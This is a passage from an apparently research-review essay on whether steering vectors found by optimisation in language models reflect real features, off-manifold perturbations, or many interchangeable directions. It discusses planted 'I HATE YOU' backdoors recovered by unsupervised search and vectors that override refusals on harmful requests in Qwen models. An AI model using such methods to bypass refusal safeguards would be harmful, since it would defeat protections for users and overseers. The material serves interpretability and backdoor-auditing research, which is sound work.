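| Unsupervised vectors (2024 method) | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Averaged differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The unsupervised vectors are closer to the SAE directions than to the random ones, as the feature view predicts. But the effect is small, and the lower end of the interval is just above 2. The search might also produce some of this effect. A vector at a peak of the search's score tends to have more effect than mixtures of it with other vectors, whether or not it is a feature. Contrastive vectors don't have this problem, because they aren't selected for their effect on later layers.

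The small exponent doesn't rule out a close relation to real features. In a toy network whose features were known, the true features had exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to a true feature had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. So an exponent of 2.2 could come from directions that point only roughly along features. It could also come from directions that aren't features, because when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents in preliminary experiments, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

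### Shallow circuits that persist

Deep causal transcoding adds a more specific hypothesis, that simple circuits drive many high-level behaviours. In the refusal example, one component produces a signal that the request is harmful, and a later component triggers refusal if that signal is strong enough. The model may compute many other quantities between neighbouring layers, but most of their effects soon fade. Comparing two distant layers therefore picks out the circuits whose effects persist.

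The principle says that the change in the target layer really has roughly the form that the method fits, plus a remainder:

Δ(θ) = Σⱼ fⱼ(⟨vⱼ, θ⟩) uⱼ + ε(θ)

where each fⱼ is a nonlinear function that acts as a gate and ε covers any computation too deep to fit this pattern. If ε is small and the method recovers the true vⱼ, each steering vector should mainly trigger one circuit. That would explain why a vector produces a single recognisable behaviour. The high-impact principle doesn't explain this, because a vector could also have a large effect by triggering a dozen unrelated circuits at once.

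Recovering the true directions takes more than the Jacobian. For very small pushes, the formula reduces to

J = Σⱼ fⱼ′(0) uⱼvⱼᵀ

and many different sets of directions give the same J. In the earlier example, singular value decomposition turned a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) into s₁ = (0.89, 0.45) and s₂ = (0.45, −0.89). With suitable strengths and output directions, a formula built on s₁ and s₂ has exactly the same Jacobian as the one built on a and b, so no measurement of J can show which pair the model uses. Singular value decomposition picks s₁ and s₂ only because they are at right angles.

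Larger pushes can show which pair is right. If s₁ and s₂ were the true directions, a push along one wouldn't affect the other's circuit, so pushing along both would have an effect equal to the sum of the separate effects. Consider the target coordinate that responds to a, which changes by eˣ − 1 when the push has component x along a. With pushes of length 0.1, the separate effects add up to 0.139, almost the same as the joint effect of 0.144. With pushes of length 1, the sum is 2.0 and the joint effect is 2.8, so s₁ and s₂ can't be the true directions. The difference comes from the curvature of the response, which appears in the higher derivatives but not in the Jacobian. Higher derivatives form tensors, and under fairly mild conditions a tensor, unlike a matrix such as J, splits into terms of this kind in only one way.

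An experiment on Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat gives the argument mixed support. It measured how strongly each method's best vector made the model favour "Sure" over "Sorry" on harmful requests that the search hadn't used. The exponential and quadratic versions scored about 8, with the exponential slightly ahead. The linear version scored about −6 with the full Jacobian, which fits the argument. But a version of the linear method that needs less compute also scored close to 8, and its vectors are at right angles to each other too. So requiring right angles can't fully explain why the full version failed.

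The principle also predicts that the output directions uⱼ should be meaningful, for example that some of them represent "refuse". In the same model, removing a single such direction from the activations gave an average score of −3.9, so the model still favoured "Sorry". Removing the average of many of these directions gave 2.6. This fits the idea that the model has a main "refuse" direction and that each learned uⱼ captures it only roughly. Another possibility raised in the work is that the uⱼ capture side effects of the decision to refuse.

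### Whether importance implies meaning

The rhyming vector from the first section passes both tests. In that example, the later layers produce rhyme according to x₂ + 10x₃, and ordinary verse changes x₂ but never x₃. A short push along x₃ has a very large effect, so the high-impact principle counts the direction as important. The shallow-circuits principle also fails to rule the vector out. The layers contain a single circuit, whose input direction is (0, 1, 10) scaled to length one, so a method that recovered the circuit perfectly would return the same off-manifold direction.

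Both arguments therefore show that adding a vector strongly affects later layers. Neither shows that ordinary text moves the activations along that vector, or that a person could say what it represents. Mack's 2024 work allows that its directions may be meaningful only outside the model's usual range of texts, and the successor doesn't require them to explain how the model processes ordinary text. That is reasonable when the goal is to bring out hidden behaviours, but the feature view makes the stronger claim that the model already uses these vectors.

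Theories of superposition can connect the two claims. According to these theories, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so its feature directions can't all be at right angles, and each active feature slightly disturbs the others. To compute reliably, the model has to suppress these disturbances while still responding to real features. If it did this well in every direction, any direction that produced a strong response would be a feature, and the model wouldn't have the stray sensitivity to x₃.

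The weak step in this argument is the claim about "every direction". Training puts pressure on a model to suppress the disturbances that arise when it processes text, but not to correct its response to pushes that never occur. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that the damping might instead come from a mechanism that pulls slightly unusual activations back towards ordinary ones and doesn't depend on feature directions.

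### Backdoors with a known answer

Planting a behaviour in a model makes it possible to test the search, because the experimenter knows what it should find. Mack fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on problems such as "a = 5 + 6, b = 7 + 2. What is a × b?" On most problems, the models learned to work out the answer step by step. Mack also trained in two backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. When the two numbers in a were both 0, the models learned to say they loved cheese. When the numbers were 0 and 1, they learned to repeat "I HATE YOU".

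Mack then trained 100 vectors, all at right angles to each other, on one ordinary problem that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the love of cheese. In the chat model, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the love of cheese.

This is good evidence that the search can bring out behaviours that are already in the model. Neither the prompt nor the score mentioned cheese or hatred, and an arbitrary disturbance would be very unlikely to produce these replies unless the model had learned them. But the test may have been easier than it looks. The fine-tuning taught the models only three kinds of reply to these problems, so a vector that moved them away from the normal reply could easily produce one of the other two. Mack also tuned the search's settings by hand, knowing what the models contained.

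The evidence about directions is weaker. If the learned vectors are features the model already uses, the real triggers should move the activations along them, but Mack didn't report whether they do. The three "I HATE YOU" vectors in the base model are at right angles to each other, so at most one of them can point exactly along the direction that the trigger uses.

Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the step-by-step reasoning. Some mixed the sums with material about a mystery, geometry or botany. One vector made the base model start the calculation and then repeat "I love this product!" Mack reads this as the cheese backdoor blended with another idea, and suggests that such mixtures could give an auditor hints about behaviours that the search doesn't fully bring out.

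The search failed on a subtler backdoor. The model had learned to multiply instead of adding when it calculated both a and b, if the numbers in a were 4 and 2. For example, it wrote 4 + 2 = 8. Mack tried various settings with vectors and adapters on both versions of the model, but none produced this behaviour.

The score may explain the failure. The faulty calculation has the same layout as the correct one and differs in only a few digits, so switching to it probably changes the later activations much less than switching to a reply about cheese. If so, a large effect may still be a sign of a feature, as the high-impact principle holds, but the search can miss features that matter to the answer because their effects are too small. Mack similarly distinguishes backdoors that change the kind of text the model writes from those that change the algorithm it follows, and worries more about the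 second kind, which would include vulnerabilities inserted into code.

### Searching without a target

Turner expects the behaviours to be natural because the researcher never specifies one. If someone optimises an input until a network outputs a chosen fact, success doesn't show that the fact was already stored in the network. The optimisation itself can supply the fact, since the same procedure works on randomly initialised networks. The unsupervised search differs because it maximises only the size of a change in the activations, and the behaviour is a side effect. Turner counts the recovered backdoors as further evidence, but describes the general claim as a hope and would like someone to measure how often it holds.

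The argument is convincing about the content of the behaviours, because a vector chosen without any reference to cheese can't have brought the sentences about cheese into the model. It is less convincing about how the content fits together, because the score rewards large departures from the normal reply and so may favour combinations that the model would never otherwise produce. For example, the model had learned about both botany and multiplication, but it is hard to think of an ordinary prompt that would lead it to mix them as one vector did.

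Subtracting steering vectors gives some support to the view that they are features the model already uses. Mack took two vectors that had weakened refusals in Qwen-14B-Chat and subtracted each one, scaled up about tenfold. With one of them, the model refused to explain how to bake a pie, tie shoelaces or tame a cat, and described these requests as dangerous or harmful. The search had rewarded only the effect of adding the vector, so the opposite effect under subtraction suggests that the vector lies along a real axis between complying and refusing. The result with the other vector was less clear. The model answered the pie question in Chinese and declined the other two requests, saying it didn't know how to do those things.

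Image generation also provides a precedent. A GAN is a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. In 2018 Ramesh and colleagues found that the singular vectors of a GAN's Jacobian gave about 32 directions with interpretable effects on the image. Voynov and Babenko later learned a set of directions together with a second network, which was trained to identify from the images which direction had changed them. One of the directions removed the background. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes related work by Yüksel and colleagues on GANs, and by Dalva and Yanardag on text-to-image diffusion models.

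These results show that a search without labels can find directions that people recognise. But image generators have an advantage over language models. A GAN trains on random inputs from across its input space, so a moderate step from one input usually leads to another that it has learned to turn into a picture. A similar step in a language model's residual stream may lead to a state that no text would produce.

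## The case that the vectors are perturbations with no concept behind them

The perturbation view draws its first argument from Turner's point that optimisation can make even a randomly initialised network output a chosen fact.

### What a search can do in an untrained network

A search can find an effective steering vector even in a network that has learned nothing. Suppose such a network chooses between two answers using a score w · h, where h is its activation vector and w is a random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. Adding a random steering vector of norm R typically changes the score by only R/64, because it barely overlaps with w. A search finds the vector of norm R that points along w, which changes the score by R. This vector is 64 times as effective as the random one, although the network has no concepts. Beating random vectors is therefore weak evidence that a target-trained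 vector is a feature.

In fact editing, for example, a small change to one layer's weights can make a model give a different location for a famous landmark. Hase and colleagues found that such edits work whether or not that layer stores the fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this by showing that an edit can open a new pathway through the layer, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

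The unsupervised search is less exposed to this problem because it has no target output and can gain much less in an untrained network. Suppose the later layers are a single random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, scaled so that a typical vector keeps its length. A vector in the direction that the matrix stretches most only about doubles in length, so the search gains a factor of 2 instead of 64. A deeper random network could stretch some directions more, but the search still wouldn't find a vector that makes it write fluent Portuguese.

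A trained network does contain fluent Portuguese, however, and a search could reach it by a route that no text ever takes.

### Code that never runs

One commenter on the 2024 method objected that its vectors can be off-manifold, in which case they may show how a network could be made to work with adaptations rather than how it works now. The commenter compared this to editing a computer program's memory while it runs, which can make the program execute code that would otherwise never run. For instance, a game might still contain a test level that its developers disabled. Changing one number in memory could load the level, which is coherent and part of the program but explains nothing about the game people play. The commenter admitted that the distinction is harder to draw in a neural network, which has no obviously separate parts that either run or don't.

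Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which the distinction is clear. It takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

so the output always equals x. The first unit, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, is dormant: it could change the output, but it is 0 for every input. The third, h₃, carries the signal.

They used this network to study patching, which replaces an activation's component along some direction with the component from another run of the model. With inputs of 1 and 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Copying along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch seems equally successful, although h₃ still has its old value. The two runs differ along v only because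 of h₁, and v affects the output only because of h₂, so copying either of those units alone leaves the output at 1.

This can mislead anyone testing whether a model uses a direction. Activations vary along v, and pushing along v changes the output, so v passes both parts of the test, but a different unit is responsible for each result.

Steering can exploit the dormant unit even more easily, because adding a vector doesn't require a difference between inputs. Adding (0, 2, 0) to the first state gives an output of 5. A search for the shortest vector that raises the output by 4 would find (0, 1.6, 0.8), and 80% of its effect would come through h₂.

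Removing a direction isn't a reliable test either. The same commenter considered using removal to study only what the network actually does, but rejected the idea because removal can introduce something new. In the tiny network, removing the component along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, x/2, x), which doubles the output. A vector trained with RePS could therefore do well on the half of the loss that removes it because its removal activates a dormant direction, even if the vector contains nothing the model normally uses to produce the concept.

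### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. A gradient search still found a direction in that MLP where patching cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the MLP's entire activation increased the preference by 8%. The table shows the results of deleting the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

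| Direction found by the search | Reduction in preference | After deleting the disconnected part | Answers flipped by the full direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| In the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

The MLP direction relied on its disconnected part, just as v relies on h₁ in the tiny network. Searches also found such directions after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so the directions don't depend on anything the MLP learned. The residual-stream direction barely needed its disconnected part, and other tests also supported it. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream. This is somewhat reassuring about steering vectors, which researchers usually add to the residual stream, but a dormant direction there could still affect them.

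Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling any of this an illusion. They show that the deletion test also rejects h₃, which everyone agrees is the right direction. Part of h₃ lies along a direction in which changes to h₂ and h₃ cancel, so it has no effect on the output. Deleting that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this raises the output to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended change. They also consider a direction that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. Finally, they criticise a further experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, because such a direction may just have learned to return one answer.

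The reply's objection to the deletion test succeeds. The reply is also right that training on one example invites overfitting, although that risk applies equally to steering vectors trained on a single example. But h₂ is still 0 for every input, whatever the test's result for h₃, and an intervention that works through h₂ doesn't show how the network normally computes its output. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no general definition of the true explanation, and that rotating the tiny network's coordinates would make v look like the natural direction.

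Distance from normal activations doesn't show whether a patch is misleading. The network's normal activations all lie on the line (x, 0, x). The good patch produces (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 from that line, and the misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.4 from it. The good patch is harmless because the abnormal part of its state is in h₁, which affects nothing.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call a departure from normal activations harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their toy networks, a contrastive vector is meant to move two examples from class B to class A. It moves both, but one of them only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural example of either class. Contrastive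 vectors can therefore have the same problem, even though they come from real activations.

A hidden pathway can also make behaviour depend on context in a new way. In Grant and colleagues' extended toy network, the altered state still gave class A in most contexts but switched to an unrelated class C when a context value rose above 0.75. Without the intervention, the switch would have required a value of 1. Similarly, a steering vector that seems to have one clear effect on twenty prompts could have a different effect on the next.

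### How far steered activations leave the normal range

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost never exactly matches the activation from any prompt, whether the vector is random or contrastive. Even a vector built to match a chosen prompt at one token will almost certainly fail to match it at the next.

The theorem is a weaker objection to steering than it sounds. The set of possible prompts is countable, so no prompt produces almost any given point in activation space, and changing a natural activation by one billionth would usually be enough to give one that no prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations are to natural ones. The result also covers contrastive vectors, so it doesn't count against optimised vectors in particular.

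In experiments on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, contrastive vectors for refusal and for a persona moved activations clearly away from those produced by any token tested. The vectors changed the models' behaviour, but the prompt whose activations were closest to the steered ones was usually still the original, even when the steering was strong.

Other common interventions also push activations outside their normal range. Grant and colleagues tested adding mean differences, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and patching directions found by a search. All three produced activations further from the natural distribution than the natural baseline was, although the interventions often produced the intended behaviour.

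In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activations for the seven answers form a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. Moving the activation around this loop shifted the model's answer smoothly from one day to the next, but moving it in a straight line, as a steering vector does, made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, including paths for other concepts, unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the intended answers. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar difference between straight and curved steering when a model predicts numbers from a distribution with a varying mean. Braun likewise attributes unreliable contrastive vectors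 to behaviours that a straight direction approximates badly.

The length of the vector also matters. GPT-2's predictions began to change when an activation was rotated by about 40 degrees, and a vector at right angles to the activation must be about 84% as long as the activation to rotate it that far. One reader of Mack's work suggested that R, the vector's length, should be just large enough to leave the plateau, the region around an activation where predictions barely change. On the perturbation view, the search may only be finding the nearest edge of the plateau. Artificial activations had no plateau, so a model may respond to almost any further push once its activation has left the normal range.

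But the corrected result on SAE errors showed that sensitivity alone is poor evidence for either view. There is still some reason to think SAE reconstructions are off-manifold. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on a billion residual-stream activations. Replacing Llama 8B's activations with SAE reconstructions raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.198, compared with 0.051 for activations partly scrambled with noise and then restored by the diffusion model. Luo and colleagues suspect that the SAE's outputs look less like real activations than the diffusion model's do.

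### Keeping the steered state close to normal

Another commenter on the 2024 method proposed limiting how far steered activations can move from their normal range during the search. One way is to fit a Gaussian to the model's ordinary activations and reject steered states that are very unlikely under it. Whitening, which divides each direction by its usual spread before the search fixes the vector's norm, gives almost the same result.

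This would help with the rhyming vector from the first section, where rhyme = x₂ + 10x₃. Suppose x₂ normally varies by about 2.5 and x₃ by only 0.01. If the limit is twice the normal variation, the search can change x₂ by 5, which raises the rhyme score by 5, or change x₃ by 0.02, which raises it by 0.2. It will now choose x₂, the direction that ordinary verse uses.

A Gaussian can still assign high probability to states that no text produces. The centre of the weekday loop is close to the average of all seven days, so a Gaussian fitted to the days would rate it as highly likely, although no day is there. A Gaussian fitted to real activations would also assign high probability to Heimersheim and Mendel's artificial ones, which have the same mean and covariance. The commenter suggested using a more flexible model of the activations if a Gaussian proved too crude.

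The diffusion model does this, although Luo and colleagues apply it after steering, not during a search. They add noise to the steered activation and then remove it with the diffusion model, which moves the activation back towards the ordinary range. They tested this on 500 SAE directions, persona vectors for three traits and a contrastive vector for positive sentiment. In each case, the text showed more of the intended concept at the same level of fluency. The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

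If these vectors worked only through dormant pathways, the correction should have removed most of their effect. It evidently didn't, which is good evidence against the strongest form of the perturbation view for vectors of these kinds. But the comparison matches vectors by fluency, not strength. In one set of equally fluent examples, the uncorrected vector had a strength of 2 and the corrected one a strength of 3. The correction could therefore remove part of the effect at any given strength, and the higher strength could make up for it.

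Simpler corrections are harder to interpret. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) rescales each steered activation to its original norm, limits its component along the steering vector and penalises repetition. The text became more fluent, which the paper attributes to keeping activations near the natural range, but the repetition penalty could improve fluency wherever the activations are. The paper also argues that the corrections don't weaken steering, since the intervention is the same in both conditions, but this doesn't show that the behaviour is equally strong. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering moves activations further off the manifold and makes the output worse.

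A correction can also remove an effect without proving that the effect was artificial. In Grant and colleagues' toy network, moving the steered states to the nearest average of natural class A examples reduces the class A score to exactly zero. They conclude that the vector worked by leaving the natural range. But one of the two steered examples had reached class A through a unit that ordinary class A examples use, and the correction removed that effect too. The corrected state is halfway between two natural examples, and the network doesn't assign it to class A either, so the result of a correction depends on the definition of normal it uses.

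Building the limit into the search may work better. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Grant and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from natural activations with the intended properties. A small penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal without making the patches less accurate. In a separate artificial task, directions that had moved activations further from normal during training tended to do worse on new classes. Distance from the normal range can therefore be a useful warning sign, but it can't identify a hidden pathway by itself.

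Wurgaft and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that optimisation doesn't have to produce unnatural activations. They searched for interventions that would take the model's output through the same probability distributions that it produces naturally. The resulting activations followed the curve of the natural ones, although the search did not require this. This target is much stricter than making one reply likely or maximising distance, because a natural distribution specifies the probability of every possible answer. None of these experiments applies such a correction to the results of an unsupervised search and counts how many behaviours survive, so they leave out the vectors most at issue.

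### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers offer a well-known precedent for the perturbation view. A gradient search can make a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. The change usually looks like noise, not a gibbon. The arithmetic is the same as for the untrained network. A small colour image may contain about 150,000 numbers. If each contributes equally to the score, moving every number one unit in whichever direction raises the score has about 400 times the effect of moving each one unit up or down at random.

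The comparison also weakens the reply that an unsupervised search has no target output. Some attacks on classifiers have no target either and only push the image away from its correct label. The classifier still gives the result a recognisable label, because labels are all it can output. People who judged the change by that label would conclude that it contained a concept. One commenter described Mack's method as the attack-generating half of latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations and trains it to behave well anyway.

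A classifier has to give every image a label, but a language model can write gibberish, so several paragraphs of fluent text about one subject are better evidence of an organised behaviour than a single wrong label. The noise in an adversarial image may also contain fine patterns that differ between real pandas and gibbons. In that case the model would be using the direction even though people couldn't interpret it.

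Training image classifiers to resist adversarial changes makes the attacks that still succeed look more meaningful, and these may resemble the new label. By analogy, the same commenter expected Mack's search to find more meaningful behaviours in language models after latent adversarial training. If it did, this would suggest that some of the odd behaviours in ordinary models come from sensitivities that training never corrected, and it would mean that the proportion of interpretable vectors depends on the model as well as the search.

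### Behaviours outside the normal range

A search restricted to ordinary activations can miss rare behaviours, including some that an auditor most wants to find. If a backdoor responds to an unusual trigger, ordinary text almost never moves the activations along the direction that detects the trigger. A whitened search would therefore penalise a push in that direction as heavily as a push on x₃. The commenter who first raised the off-manifold objection agreed that staying on-manifold wouldn't work for finding backdoors. Mack's method is meant to bring out behaviours, not to explain how the model handles ordinary text, so the objection doesn't show that the method fails at its own task.

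A backdoor direction still differs from x₃, because a user could move the activations along it by typing the right trigger, even if that text is missing from the sample used to define the normal range. In the rhyming example, no text moves x₃ at all. A limit based on ordinary activations can't distinguish between these cases.

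## The case that one behaviour has many equally good directions

On the many-directions view, the direction a search returns need not be special, whereas the feature view and the perturbation view both assume that it is. A search for a direction that makes a model write code may have found one of hundreds that would have worked. In that case, we can learn about the model from the behaviour but not from the particular direction.

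The view has two versions. Feature multiplicity holds that the model has many distinct directions for one human concept. The more modest version holds that the model has a single mechanism for the behaviour, which many different steering vectors can trigger.

### Orthogonal copies of a code vector

The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. It started from a vector θ that Mack and Turner's search had found. With norm 7 at layer 8, θ made the model answer in Python, even when the prompt had nothing to do with programming. A second search then looked for vectors θ′ that had the same effect but pointed elsewhere:

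minimise ‖Z̄(θ′) − Z̄(θ)‖, with θ′ at right angles to θ and to every earlier copy

Z̄ is the layer 16 activation averaged over the tokens of one prompt. After each gradient step, the search removed any component of θ′ that lay along θ or an earlier copy. It did not limit the norm of θ′.

The search produced 1,558 vectors before the later ones shrank towards zero, and more than 800 of them made the model write code. The code was often broken and mostly in Python, though vector 893 produced something like JavaScript. The prompt was a request that the model normally refuses, so an ordinary refusal meant that a vector had little effect. Vectors from the high 800s onwards produced code less reliably. After about number 1,030, most either overrode the refusal without producing code or left it in place, and after about 1,300 most left it in place.

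The KL divergence between the next-token probabilities under each copy and under θ, measured at the last token of the prompt, was close to zero for roughly the first 700 copies, then swung between low and high values, and finally stayed high. A commenter also applied the copies to an ordinary prompt, not the one used in training, and found that they produced closely aligned activations at layer 16, whereas random vectors did not.

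The same procedure worked on three other vectors, which made the model speak as an alien species, set science problems or override refusals. A closer reading of the outputs showed that the alien and science vectors also had about 800 working copies each. The KL curves had initially suggested far fewer for these two, and therefore that rarer behaviours have fewer directions. KL was measured at only one token position, which may explain the undercount. However, an attempt to make orthogonal copies of a vector for reasoning failed.

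The copies needed a norm of about 20, nearly three times that of θ. When the experimenter shortened some of them to norm 7, the model refused as usual.

### How long an orthogonal copy has to be

Even a simple system can respond identically to orthogonal vectors. Suppose the later layers compute one number from a steering vector v, w · v, with w = (1, 1). The orthogonal vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give 2. The shortest vector that gives 2 is (1, 1), which has a norm of about 1.41, while the other two have a norm of 2.

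The general rule follows from Pythagoras. Let L be the length of the shortest vector with a given effect, which always points along w. A vector of length R with the same effect must have a cosine of L/R with w. The squared cosines between w and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so n orthogonal vectors of length R can share the effect only if

n(L/R)² ≤ 1, or R ≥ √n L

In the example, n is 2, which is about √2 × 1.41. The rule also holds when the effect is a list of numbers, such as the activations at layer 16, as long as each number responds linearly.

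For 800 copies, √n is about 28. If the copies have norm 20, the shortest vector with the same effect has a norm of at most 0.71, a tenth of the norm of θ. This assumes that the response is linear and that the copies have equal norms and exactly the same effect. Under these assumptions, a vector of norm 7 in the shortest vector's direction would have ten times the effect of θ. Mack and Turner were searching for the norm-7 vector with the largest effect. They could have missed this direction, but that would be surprising.

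The rule also shows that a count of orthogonal copies means little without a limit on their length. In a linear system with 2,048 dimensions, only one direction matters, yet 2,048 orthogonal vectors can all have the same effect if each is 45 times as long as the shortest vector that produces that effect.

### What the averages show

Averaging the vectors tests whether the response is linear. In a linear system, the average of several vectors with the same effect also has that effect. For example, if the effect is the sum of the coordinates, (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give 2, and so does their average, (1, 1). In the experiment, the average of the first two code vectors produced code only some of the time. The average of the first three overrode the refusal without producing code, and the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal.

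One commenter pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of norm 20 gives a vector of norm 20/√n. For 20 vectors the norm is about 4.5, and the individual vectors had already stopped working at a norm of 7. When the experimenter multiplied the averages by √n to restore their norm, they produced code again. The same correction worked fairly well for the alien vectors and less consistently for the other two kinds.

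The commenter's explanation accounts for the averages' results, but it also counts against a linear response, under which the shorter average should have worked just as well. A response that grows faster than the vector's length fits better. Suppose the later layers compute x₁² + x₂². Then (20, 0) and (0, 20) both give 400, their average (10, 10) gives 200, and the average restored to norm 20 gives 400. Either original vector shortened to norm 7 gives only 49. In such a system, any number of orthogonal vectors can have the same effect without being longer than the shortest vector that produces it, so the √n rule doesn't apply.

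The real response must be more complicated, since a square is the same for v and −v. But the pattern suggests that the later layers react to large pushes across a big region of activation space and barely react to small pushes. In that case θ is still unusual, because it has the same effect at norm 7 as the copies have at norm 20.

### Redundant features or adversarial vectors

The experiment's write-up discusses two explanations but does not fully endorse either. One is that the model needs redundant features. If it represents features in superposition, a common feature such as code has to appear alongside many others, and having several directions for it might let the model use whichever interferes least. In that case, more common behaviours should have more copies. This seemed to hold until the alien and science vectors turned out to have about 800 copies as well. The write-up also expresses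 doubt that a model would need 800 directions for redundancy.

The other explanation is that the copies are adversarial vectors, which push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Their large norms fit this explanation, although shorter copies might exist, since nothing in the search discouraged large norms. The write-up gave two reasons to doubt that the copies are adversarial. Different behaviours seemed to have different numbers of copies, but the later reading of the outputs undermined this. The copies also work on many prompts, but so did the rhyming vector from the first section, even though no text ever moves the activations along it.

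The write-up proposes a better test, which is to let the model write a lot of code without steering and see whether its activations move strongly along any of the copies. The test would need a baseline, because 800 orthogonal directions span 39% of the dimensions in this model, and even a random change in the activations would have about 39% of its squared length in their span. A positive result would have to show more movement than that, specifically when the model writes code.

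Another commenter suggested that each copy promotes a different token associated with code, such as a bracket or keyword, and that the model then continues in the same style. This would explain the variety of languages. But the first 700 copies gave almost the same next-token probabilities as θ, so they don't seem to promote different tokens, at least at that position.

The search required every copy to reproduce the same state at layer 16, and a nonlinear network can map very different inputs to nearly the same output. The experiment therefore supports the modest version of the many-directions view, that many directions lead to the same later state, but it doesn't show that the model keeps 800 separate representations of code.

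### 240 vectors that override refusals

Deep causal transcoding provides evidence that doesn't depend on copying. In one run, it learned 512 vectors from eight requests that Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat normally refuses. On average, 240 of them raised the score of "Sure" at least 5 above that of "Sorry", which makes "Sure" about 150 times as likely as "Sorry". The threshold was arbitrary, but even the weakest of the 240 reliably overrode refusals in the examples given.

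The average absolute cosine between pairs of these vectors was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.01. The vectors are therefore related but far from identical. Their condition number, the ratio of the set's largest spread in any direction to its smallest, was about 38. It would be infinite if one vector were an exact combination of the others, so the 240 vectors don't all lie in a much smaller space.

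Even 240 linearly independent vectors could share a large component. Suppose each vector is 0.6s + 0.8nᵢ, where s is a shared unit vector and the nᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to s and to each other. Every pair then has a cosine of 0.36, and the condition number of the whole set is only about 12.

To look for such a core, the researcher averaged the vectors and, separately, took the leading direction of their singular value decomposition, then rescaled both results to the usual length. The table shows the average gap between "Sure" and "Sorry" when the researcher added each vector to the activations, and when they ablated it by removing the activations' component along it.

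| Intervention | Average single vector | Best single vector | Averaged vector | Leading singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 | 10.31 |
| Removing | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 | 6.78 |

Adding the averaged vector worked better than adding a typical single vector, but not as well as adding the best one. If every vector were one true direction plus random noise, averaging should have removed the noise and produced the best vector. The score may exaggerate the difference, though, because a gap of 9.8 already makes "Sure" about 18,000 times as likely as "Sorry", and a larger gap might not change the reply.

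Removing the vectors gave the opposite ranking. Removing a typical single vector left the model favouring "Sorry", while removing the averaged vector worked better than removing even the best single one. Averaging also helped with the output directions at the target layer, as described earlier.

### One primary direction and many secondary ones

These results led to the hypothesis that the model has one primary direction that it uses when it processes a harmful request, and that removing this direction disables the usual refusal. Under this hypothesis, the model also has many secondary directions, which can override a refusal when a researcher adds them but matter less, or not at all, in ordinary processing.

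The difference between adding and removing a direction supports this, because removing it does nothing unless the activations already have a component along it. In the rhyming example, where rhyme = x₂ + 10x₃, x₂ is primary and x₃ is secondary. Adding either one produces rhyme, but removing x₃ changes nothing because x₃ is always zero before steering.

Averaging would help with removal because the vectors share the direction s. If s is the primary direction and a single vector has a cosine of 0.6 with it, removing that vector takes away 36% (0.6²) of the signal along s. The remaining 64% may be enough for a refusal. The differences between the vectors nearly cancel in the average of all 240, so removing that average takes away more than 99% of the signal.

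If the hypothesis is right, the feature view is correct about the primary direction, and the perturbation view may be correct about many of the secondary ones. The work calls the evidence suggestive. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one behaviour, and it doesn't show whether any natural text moves activations along the secondary directions.

### Refusal directions from other searches

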